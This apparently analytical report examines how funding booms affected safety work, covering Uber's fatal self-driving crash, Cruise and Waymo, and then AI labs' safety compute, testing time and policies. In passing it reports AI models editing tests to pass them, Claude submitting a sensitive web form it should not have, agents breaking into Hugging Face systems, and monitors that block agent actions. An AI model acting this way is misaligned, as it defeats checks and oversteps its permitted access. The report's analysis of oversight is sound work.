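The Volvo that Uber modified also came with an emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off during self-driving because the Volvo's radar might interfere with Uber's. Thatcham Research, a British testing body, recreated the crash on a track with a standard Volvo, which either stopped in time or slowed a great deal. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed the frequency of its own radars and left the Volvo system on.

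That left the operator as the last safeguard. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one watching the road and one noting problems on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet. Uber had a camera pointed at each operator but rarely looked at the recordings. When it did, between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule on phones.

Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations managed safety alongside other duties, with no experience in that role. Uber could have afforded a dedicated manager. Business Insider put the unit's spending in 2018 at $600 million a year, and some of its sources said it was closer to $1 billion.

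### How far schedule pressure explains it

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB blames the operator's distraction and lists Uber's poor risk assessment, supervision and safety culture as contributing factors. The statement doesn't mention deadlines, rivals or investors. The evidence for schedule pressure comes mostly from journalists, and it is much stronger for some of Uber's decisions than for others.

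The evidence that the boom weakened safety work is strongest for Uber's switch from two operators to one per car. Uber told the NTSB that the change let it run more test vehicles. Matousek's *Uber employees were reportedly panicking* relays The New York Times' finding that Uber made the change while trying to launch a ride service "as quickly as possible". The Times also found that Uber's total test mileage rose from one million in September 2017 to over three million by the time of the crash. Some employees warned managers that a lone operator might stop paying attention. Uber replied that the second person's role had been to collect feedback and had never included safety. The NTSB accepted that a tablet had made note-taking simpler, but concluded that removing the second person had removed a safeguard.

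The evidence on braking is less clear. Business Insider interviewed seven current and former employees and read internal emails. In November 2017, while managers were preparing a demonstration ride for Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, a product document set a goal of no more than one "bad experience" per ride. Two days later, several engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard. They said this was for safety, because the software detected obstacles that weren't there and an unnecessary emergency stop could cause a rear-end crash. One employee pointed out that gentler responses would also make the ride smoother. Safety and comfort could both have been motives. But Uber could also have kept the cars off public roads until the software could be trusted to brake, though that would have made the schedule harder to meet.

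For the Volvo brakes, there is no sign of anything except a technical problem, though engineers with more time might have solved it sooner.

Uber showed other signs of haste. Some employees told Business Insider that the company paid bonuses for hitting milestones quickly. Uber said that only a few people received them and that they had since ended. It admitted that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives", because operators may hesitate to take control when their employer is counting the miles between interventions. *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) describes a leaked email in which a manager, Robbie Miller, warned Uber's leaders about frequent accidents.

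Whether this counts as distortion depends on what Uber could have known. *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that the cars had trouble with construction zones and tall vehicles, and were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles per intervention. Waymo reported over 5,500 miles in California, and General Motors 1,200. Companies count interventions differently, but that doesn't explain a 400-fold gap between Uber and Waymo. Uber had these figures and still planned to open a service within the year, which a careful manager would have postponed.

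Easy money wasn't the only source of the pressure. Khosrowshahi had considered closing the unit, and its leaders feared for their jobs. A boom can raise the progress expected of a lagging team, so that people in a well-funded unit act as if the money were about to run out.

After the crash, Uber created an independent safety department, brought back the second operator and tested only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph. It expected to finish a full safety management system by 2024. A month after the crash, Khosrowshahi said he was "absolutely committed" to self-driving, but Uber later gave up the work in search of profit, according to Automotive World. It sold the unit to a rival, Aurora, in December 2020, more than three years before the safety system was due.

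### Argo and Cruise

Argo AI, a startup owned by Ford and Volkswagen, closed in October 2022 after failing to attract new investors. Ford took a $2.7 billion charge on its stake and said that profitable, fully self-driving cars at scale were a long way off. Argo lost funding because expectations fell, not because of a serious crash or a regulator's order. The closure ended Argo's safety work, but it also took its cars off the road, which removed any danger they posed.

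At Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors, an accident came first. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It called the cars unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting their safety, saying Cruise had at first not shown officials the part of the video that showed the dragging. Cruise disputed this. Within days it halted driverless operations across the country, and by the end of the year it had lost its chief executive and laid off about 900 people, roughly a quarter of its staff. General Motors cut Cruise's budget after the collision and the suspension.

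General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and expense of building up the service. An industry-wide bust is an unlikely explanation, since by Geurkink's count investment in self-driving nearly quadrupled that year. GM gave up on a damaged company while other investors were returning to the industry.

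None of this shows a surviving fleet becoming more careless because money was short. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) offers a weak test. It divides reported incidents by the autonomous miles that companies drove in California from December 2020 to November 2024, a period that includes the peak and the whole bust. The rate fell slightly, but the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). With 23.4 million miles and 1.67 incidents per million, there were only about 39 incidents, some outside California and some mere software glitches, so a modest rise in carelessness could easily go undetected.

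### Waymo's crash record

Waymo survived, and has published the most evidence. Its researchers estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same miles in the same places, and compare that with its own count:

$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{crashes observed}}{\text{human rate} \times \text{miles driven}}$$

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of these studies. Over 7.1 million miles with no human driver, Waymo's cars had 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury than the human benchmark, and 55 percent fewer crashes reported to the police. In a later study, which covered 56.7 million miles and sorted crashes into eleven types, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

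Another comparison uses insurance claims, which record harm for which someone seeks compensation from Waymo. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the comparison covered 25.3 million miles and found that Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers generally. The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent when measured against recent cars with modern driver-assistance systems, which answers the complaint that Waymo compares its new cars with older human-driven ones.

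The reductions are large, but the injury figure rests on very few events. The study, which Waymo did with the insurer Swiss Re, found two injury claims where human drivers would have had about 26. Allowing only for chance variation in the number of claims, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 72 to 99 percent, and even the low end would be impressive.

Critics have stronger reasons to doubt the result. Waymo's staff did much of the research, and the result depends on the human benchmark, which needs corrections for road type, vehicle type and the minor crashes that people never report. Waymo also chooses where and when its cars drive, so its record on familiar streets may not hold in new cities or on motorways. Crash counts also miss dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had been driving past stopped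 school buses, which is illegal and can kill a child, although it had not done so by then.

Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo with human drivers. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026. At the US rate of about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, the expected number of deaths for average drivers over the same distance is two or three.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids one weakness by not using mileage. It examines the mix of crashes in the federal reports of every company operating without a driver from 2021 to 2024. Intersection and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share than they do for human drivers, as they should if Waymo's studies are right. This is a useful check because the crash reports are compulsory. But the mix doesn't measure how often cars crash, since a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

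### Waymo's money, and Tesla

Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion (Browning, 2026, *Waymo secures $5bn loan to accelerate robotaxi expansion*). By Crunchbase's figure, the whole industry raised less than $16 billion in 2021. Waymo opened in its fifteenth American city in September and borrowed money for the first time in October. It has 4,000 cars and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

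The loan was for $5 billion, at 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate (Dina, 2026, *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*). The margin alone costs about $260 million a year. Cohn and Wardlaw linked heavier debt to more workplace injuries, but this loan is only about 4 percent of Waymo's value, so it is unlikely to reduce the company's safety budget. The fivefold expansion is a bigger test, because Waymo built its record while adding cars slowly, and there is no record yet of how safely it operates during rapid growth.

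Tesla took a different route to carrying passengers, with investors rewarding it for the idea of self-driving cars long before it had a service. Its shares soared in 2016 after an analyst speculated that its electric cars would become a self-driving fleet. It began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, almost nine years after Elon Musk promised the drive across America. Axios' *Mobility's new Big Three* (2026) ranks it with Waymo and Uber, which offers other companies' self-driving cars through its app.

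The first Austin cars carried a Tesla employee in the passenger seat to watch for trouble, a precaution that Uber had dropped in 2017. Like other companies, Tesla had to report crashes to NHTSA, but it withheld the descriptions in its early reports as confidential business information, so outsiders could count the crashes but not learn what had happened in them. Tesla's long delay may show that the company resisted its own hype, or only that the technology didn't work.

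### Who invested in safety, and why

One explanation for Waymo's record is a patient owner. Google started the project in 2009, and Waymo took no outside money until 2020. Hype affected Waymo too. In 2018 it planned to buy up to 62,000 minivans and 20,000 Jaguars, and eight years later it has 4,000 cars. But Alphabet let the plan slip. At Cruise, by contrast, the Japanese investor SoftBank promised $1.35 billion on condition that the cars were ready for commercial service. General Motors bought SoftBank's stake in March 2022 and put in the $1.35 billion itself. Terms like SoftBank's reward a launch, because a tester who finds a reason to wait also delays the payment.

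An owner's patience alone doesn't explain much, however. General Motors backed Cruise for more than eight years, and Uber's unit had a huge budget but no safety manager. A patient owner gives engineers time, but someone still has to use that time for safety work. Alphabet wasn't entirely insulated from the bust, since Waymo laid off staff in 2023 and shelved its self-driving lorries.

Permits and reporting duties have better-documented effects. In December 2016 California's motor vehicle department revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars because the company was testing them without a permit, and Uber moved them to Arizona, which didn't require one. The NTSB later criticised Arizona for not reviewing the safety of applications, and listed the state's weak oversight among the factors in Herzberg's death. The comparison is imperfect because Uber got its California permit a few months later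 and could have made the same mistakes there. But a state review before testing would at least have given officials a chance to ask who the safety manager was.

California stopped Cruise's driverless cars 22 days after the collision by suspending the company's permit. Without a permit to suspend, the state would have needed a court case or Cruise's cooperation. A company that knows its permit can be suspended has more to lose from an accident, which in the earlier budget model raises $L$, its own loss from failure. The permit didn't prevent the collision, though. Two months earlier, California had let Cruise sell rides in San Francisco at all hours.

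Reporting requirements can also backfire. California required companies to publish how often operators took over from the software, and the press ranked companies by the figures. Uber's trouble with "perverse incentives" came from this measure. Crash reports are harder to game because the other driver, the police and the insurer also know about the crash, while takeovers happen in private.

The funding climate is the explanation that fits the timing worst, because Uber's crash came in the boom and Cruise's in the bust. Cruise was hurrying when money in the industry was scarce, partly because General Motors had told investors to expect $1 billion of revenue from it in 2025. Caskey and Ozel's work on firms straining to meet forecasts may be more useful here than the venture totals, because a revenue target can put pressure on a company at any point in the cycle. The funding climate clearly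 changed which companies stayed in business. Asplund, in *Booking.com of robotaxi*, estimates that the first wave of companies spent more than $30 billion before Cruise, Argo and Uber's unit were gone.

Of the three explanations, permits and mandatory reports have the most direct evidence, and an owner willing to miss deadlines has the next most direct. Both conclusions rest on evidence from only a few companies.

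### The companies missing from the record

Crash data are still far better than anything available for chatbots. Injuries are comparable across companies, the law requires companies to report them, and human drivers provide a baseline. The weak point is that federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. Outsiders can calculate Waymo's crash rate mainly because Waymo chooses to publish its mileage, and a company with a bad rate would have a strong incentive not to.

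Survivors also distort the picture. Only Waymo has driven far enough to measure, and it was able to drive that far partly because it never had a crash like Uber's. Luck plays a part in that. Uber had driven about three million miles. Over that distance, a car exactly as safe as an average American driver has roughly a 3.6 percent chance of being in a fatal crash. If ten companies each tested such a car for three million miles, the chance that at least one of them would have a death is

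$$1 - (1 - 0.036)^{10} \approx 0.31$$

So one death somewhere in the industry was never very unlikely, and by itself it doesn't prove that Uber was the most reckless company testing at the time. What investigators found at Uber is stronger evidence against it. Nobody investigated the companies without a fatal crash in the same way, and some of them may also have relied on a single tired operator and a camera that no one checked, but had better luck.

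## What has the generative AI boom done to safety work inside AI companies?

Generative AI has no equivalent of the self-driving industry's crash reports, so outsiders have mostly had to judge how seriously developers take safety from the computing power and staff they assign to it and the research they publish. Each of these measures has large weaknesses. There is better evidence on how the companies behaved during the boom after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, especially how long they tested their models and how they rewrote their safety policies.

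### Six percent of research computing power

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the most direct figure in September 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, the company estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its R&D compute (the computing power used for research and training, as opposed to serving customers) between 13 and 20 July 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers report how much of their research AI systems do, how well people oversee those systems, and where the computing power goes.

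A figure from a single week can mislead. Suppose safety researchers use 6 units of computing power every week and everyone else in research uses 94. If the company starts a training run that takes another 100 units, the safety share falls from 6 to 3 percent, although safety researchers use as much as before. Anthropic also calculated the figure itself, though it plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations check figures like this one.

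The share is a poor measure of effort, because safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a leading model. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic made this point itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an extreme case, in which nine Claude agents worked on a safety research problem for a total of 800 hours, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings. They closed 97 percent of the performance gap that defined the task, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. The agents used about $18,000 of computing power, an amount Anthropic as a whole now spends in roughly 14 seconds.

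Anthropic's spending on safety has almost certainly grown, whatever has happened to safety's share. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's computing spending at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. Safety work gets 6 percent of R&D spending, so if R&D is a fraction $f$ of the total, safety gets $2.4f billion a year. That is more than Anthropic's entire computing bill for 2023 if $f$ is above 18 percent, which it very probably is.

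### Counting people and publications

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people working on safety at generative AI companies "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", which would mean a few hundred. That is very few for an industry with such high valuations, but the number depends on who counts as a safety worker. An engineer who spends half her week building filters against misuse could be counted as one safety worker, half of one or none.

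Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that the number of people working full-time on AI safety rose from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025. His figures include universities and non-profits, so they don't show how much of that growth took place inside AI companies. Headcounts will also be a less useful measure of safety work if AI agents keep taking over research.

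*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimated how the share of safety work in three AI companies' publications had changed over time. It collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, then used a language model to estimate from each title how likely the work was to be about safety. The estimated share fell steadily at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind.

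Anthropic's fall is surprising because the company has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. But the fall may only mean that its product teams began to publish more, since the share of safety posts can fall while their number rises.

The numbers are also small. Anthropic's 86 posts over five years average about 17 a year. If 9 of 17 are about safety, the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. The study pools neighbouring years, which makes the trend more reliable than any single year's figure. But titles are a poor guide to whether a post is about safety when it covers a method, such as training on human feedback, that makes models both more useful and safer.

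### What became of OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The team was led by OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised to dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work.

Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's Superalignment team had never received anything close to the 20% of computing power the company had promised it, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the same month. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and soon joined Anthropic to continue similar work. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

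The promise was also vague, and Fortune's sources didn't know whether it meant 20 percent every year or 20 percent spread over four years. Either way, the 20 percent was of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. The table assumes that this computing power equalled 100 units, one year's use at the time, and that the company's use then tripled each year. Josh You finds that OpenAI's spending has grown about that fast.

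| Year | OpenAI's total use | Safety team's share at 20 units a year | Safety team's share at 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share of the company's computing power would have fallen below 1 percent by the fourth year. Such a promise can hold through a boom only if it is tied to future computing power.

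### What counts as a capability activity

Other methods besides training on human feedback also belong to both safety and capability work. *Alignment and capabilities*, a forum post, gives the example of debate, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. In the researchers' test, this method of supervision also improved accuracy. The judge, a program that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit, named the digit correctly 59 percent of the time when the pixels were random and 89 percent of the time when two debaters chose them.

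Training a model not to cheat is similar. If a coding model learns to pass tests by editing them, correcting this is safety work because it makes the model more honest. It also makes the model's programs run, which customers pay for.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) breaks down an imaginary AI company's computing power to show what a public disclosure might contain. Capability research takes 64 percent, other research 4 percent, and the classifiers that screen for misuse another 4 percent. The rest serves customers, supplies training data or stands idle. The same company can report very different safety shares depending on what it counts as safety.

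| What the company counts as safety | Out of what | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Research with almost no capability benefit | All computing power | 4% |
| Research with almost no capability benefit | R&D compute | 6% |
| The same research plus misuse classifiers | All computing power | 8% |
| The same research plus misuse classifiers | R&D compute plus classifiers | 11% |
| The same research plus a tenth of capability research, relabelled because it also helps safety | R&D compute | 15% |

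Dean and Larsen would classify every job with any capability benefit as capabilities, even if it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to err in that direction. They want a definition that still works when companies rename their projects to get around it. They note that calling everything an AI company does "capabilities" would meet all their requirements but leave the company no room to spend computing power on safety, so they exempt some narrow kinds of safety work and product development. They are not very concerned about how work that uses little computing power is classified.

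These definitions are meant to let companies or governments limit capability research. Their strictness suits that purpose because companies would have a strong incentive to pass capability work off as safety. But they are too strict for measuring safety effort. Dean and Larsen's rule would not count debate or training against cheating as safety work, so a company could do a lot of useful safety work and still report a small share.

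Auditors could at least stop companies from choosing whichever definition looks best. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants them to check that a company uses its visible computing power as claimed and isn't hiding more. Dean and Larsen think such audits could keep errors to about 6 percent even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. That is accurate enough to distinguish a company that devotes 64 percent of its computing power to capability research from one that devotes 20 percent. But the error is about as large as the safety shares, so an audit could miss a halving of safety work.

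### Less time to test

It is easier to check how AI companies test their models than how much they spend on safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing eight people who knew the process, that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to check new models for dangerous abilities, down from months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers had less than a week with the newer o3. The sources blamed competitive pressure for the shorter testing time.

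OpenAI replied that it had automated many tests and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could well explain part of the reduction in testing time, because a program can run a million test questions overnight. It is a less convincing explanation for abilities that testers find by exploring, if some of those took two months to discover in GPT-4. The FDA's drug reviews are a loose parallel, since drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems. Nobody has shown that shorter testing let a dangerous OpenAI model through.

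Anthropic had a different kind of lapse. Its filters against bioweapon questions were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over about 11 months, according to a company disclosure described in *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026). Contractors are easier to trace than the public, so the danger was probably modest. But Anthropic was not short of money, and filters were among the safeguards it was proudest of. Fast growth is a plausible explanation, because it adds internal systems faster than anyone checks them.

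### Safety policies with a way out

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, according to its *Transparency Hub*. The policy set thresholds for dangerous abilities and the safeguards each would require. If the company couldn't provide them in time, it would pause. Other developers followed with their own frameworks.

Several of these frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if its rivals do. OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025, a few days after the Financial Times article. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements, provided it says so publicly, judges that the change doesn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic's policy already had a similar clause, which allowed weaker safeguards if a rival's behaviour already posed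 a serious risk, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to it. If it used the clause, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act.

OpenAI's clause still requires it to keep its safeguards above the rival's, a limit that Anthropic's clause lacked. Either clause becomes easier to invoke as a boom attracts competitors. If each rival independently has a 10 percent chance of releasing a dangerous system without proper safeguards, the chance that at least one does so is 19 percent with two rivals and 57 percent with eight.

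In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that such promises made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company replaced the commitment with published goals and regular reports. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* covers protecting models from theft, preventing misuse, making models behave well, and policy.

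A goal constrains a company less than a promise to stop. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests that rules work better than rewards when performance is hard to measure, and a pause commitment was such a rule. Without it, managers decide case by case, and the pressure to continue is greatest when a launch is worth the most. Still, a promise that a company would break under pressure protects nobody, and Anthropic's decision at least made its position clear.

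### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". In it, the center accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the withdrawn pause commitment. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, and The Next Web reported that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

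Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had answered much the same charge in October, when the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed nine things that worried him about the company. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the list included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending to speed up AI research, and the weaker scaling policy. It also included the remark, made after the White House accord on AI that September, that "you can't do safety from second place".

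Amodei called the spending ordinary business and defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility. He conceded the company could have handled some of the other items better. He then listed steps that had helped safety and cost Anthropic money, including supporting a Californian AI safety law, building strict filters against biological misuse, delaying a powerful model, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. More broadly, he argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if it is among the leaders.

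Mowshowitz accepts that these steps had downsides, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to take them. The lists can't settle the matter because each side chose its own examples. Amodei's argument is also hard to test. It implies that Anthropic should stay at the front in a boom whether or not the rest of the industry follows its example, and a company that cared only about winning would also stay at the front.

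### More testing, and more of it in public

The companies now publish much more about their testing than they did in 2022. Anthropic issues a report with each new model and, since the policy change, a broader risk report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, devotes dozens of pages to whether the company's models might secretly work against it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), from October, describes smaller incidents, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have.

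Monitoring has grown as well. IT之家 reports that in August 2026 Anthropic's software checked more than a billion decisions by its AI agents before they took effect, and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 records a week, of which people look at roughly the 50 most urgent. This is far more safety work than the company could have done in 2023, but it also has far more to monitor because agents now do much of its research.

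Some of the work has become more productive. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal system that could find ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October 2026. This is an achievement on a problem the company had described as uncertain, but Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, so it is weaker evidence than an outsider's verdict.

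Outside evaluators have begun to judge AI companies' claims about risk. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, saw unpublished evidence from Anthropic for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. Competition still limits what even a cooperative company will publish. In a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

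### The call to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to jointly slow the development of the most capable models. The forum post *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026) gives his two reasons: AI systems across the industry had begun to build their successors, and a group of agents had broken into the live systems of the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace of AI development.

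Anthropic published its measurements days later to support such a plan. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, notes that the company considers computing power one of the easiest inputs for outsiders to verify. His publication, SiliconANGLE, had already reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call.

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He suggested basing them partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures in reply. But Kaplan warned that pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage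 of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code, so a company could respect the limit and still make its models much more capable.

Chief executives who ask to be slowed down are at least saying something their investors may not want to hear. But calling for a joint slowdown requires little of them until the others agree, and warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also advertise it. Anthropic didn't slow down in the meantime. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

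The White House accord has produced firmer commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The accord is voluntary and its auditors have no record yet, but a deadline for appointing a safety manager would have been an improvement at Uber's self-driving unit, which had none. President Trump has meanwhile ruled out slowing AI down. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as writing "Whoever wins AI, WINS!"

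### Does hype explain any of this?

Many of the boom's expectations have proved accurate, which weakens the case that hype distorted safety spending. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $65 billion in July 2026, up from $47 billion in May, and OpenAI's passed $40 billion, according to Financial Times figures cited in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026). METR estimates that model capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

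Other expectations are still unproven. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, or about $1.4 trillion a year on average. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annual revenue is about a thirteenth of that yearly average. Other companies will also earn money from this investment, but revenue has to grow enormously to justify it.

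A company can let safety's share fall without misjudging anything. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which research progress equals $L^{0.55}C^{0.45}$, where $L$ is research labour, by people and AI systems, and $C$ is R&D compute. Suppose the company values a unit of progress at $V$ and pays $p$ for a unit of computing power. It should keep buying until the last unit is worth exactly what it costs:

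$$0.45\,V\left(\frac{L}{C}\right)^{0.55} = p \quad\text{which gives}\quad C = L\left(\frac{0.45\,V}{p}\right)^{1/0.55}$$

If AI doubles what researchers can do, $L$ doubles, and so does the computing power they should get. Tadepalli uses this to explain why a company whose researchers speed up would buy many more chips. But AI speeds up safety researchers too, as the nine Claude agents showed. If it speeds up both groups equally, safety researchers' computing power should also double, and safety's share of computing power shouldn't change.

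Safety's share of computing power falls if the company comes to value capability progress more without valuing safety progress more. Doubling $V$ for capability work multiplies its computing power by $2^{1/0.55}$, or about 3.5. A company that gave 10 units to safety and 90 to capabilities would then give 10 and about 317, so safety's share would drop from 10 to 3 percent. That drop is a distortion only if the company has overestimated the value of capability progress.

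The reasons companies and their staff gave point mainly to competition. The Financial Times' sources blamed it for the short tests, OpenAI's clause is about other developers, and Kaplan cited competitors when Anthropic dropped its promise. Competition for a real prize would produce all three, even without hype. Hype could still have made the race worse if companies overestimated how close their rivals were, as in Choi and colleagues' model, where firms rush because they expect others to. No public evidence shows that companies made this mistake.

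OpenAI's promise to reserve 20 percent of its chips for controlling superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is the clearest case in which high expectations raised planned safety spending. The company justified the promise by saying that superintelligence could arrive within the decade. A company with modest hopes for its technology would have had no reason to make such a promise. The same excitement brought customers to ChatGPT, which gave OpenAI more profitable uses for those chips. Excitement plausibly explains both why OpenAI made the promise and why it didn't keep it.

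### What a record over time would have to show

A series of safety shares would help only if the company kept the same definition throughout and published the amounts as well. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks, which would give 26 figures a year. If training runs and other events move the share up or down by about 2 percentage points each time, the difference between two yearly averages has a standard error of

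$$2\sqrt{\frac{2}{26}} \approx 0.55 \text{ points}$$

A fall from 6 to 4 percent would then stand out, but a fall from 6 to 5 percent would be hard to tell from chance.

Even if the safety share had clearly fallen since 2022, the timing alone would not show why, because the models, their revenue, the number of competitors and the supply of chips have all grown over the same years. The table lists some patterns that would help to separate these possible causes.

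| What the record shows | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The share falls as forecasts rise, and later revenue meets the forecasts | A race for a real prize |
| The share falls as forecasts rise, and later revenue falls far short | Hype, if the forecasts were unreasonable when the company made them |
| The share falls at the same rate whether forecasts rise or fall | Growth, or safety work that needs fewer chips |
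| The share falls, but the number of serious failures per user falls too | Safety work has become more productive |
| The share recovers when investors lose interest, though the models keep improving | Investors' expectations, whether or not they were accurate |

The most useful evidence would come from an event that changed investors' enthusiasm but not the technology, such as a slump in share prices that began outside the AI industry. The 2004 tax cut was similar in that it changed firms' cash without changing their factories. Companies would also have to disclose what they expected at the time, because they could cut safety's share based on either an honest forecast that turned out wrong or one that nobody inside the company believed.

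## Do disappointed customers pay for reliability?

Businesses that buy AI systems can fund reliability work, as developers do. A business that has lost customers to a faulty chatbot might pay for monitoring or switch to a supplier whose product fails less often. If many buyers reacted this way, disappointment would move money into reliability work. In 2017, some companies responded to disappointing Messenger bots by adding menus and human backup, but others gave up on chatbots altogether.

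### From the peak to the trough

Gartner placed generative AI at the peak of inflated expectations in August 2023. A year later, Gartner (2024) placed it past the peak, as businesses turned from the models themselves to uses that would earn a return. By August 2025 it was in the trough, according to BigDATAwire (2025), and fewer than half of organisations had formal policies to track who used it and who was accountable. That month, Gartner (2025) placed AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, at the peak. They were still there in Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals*.

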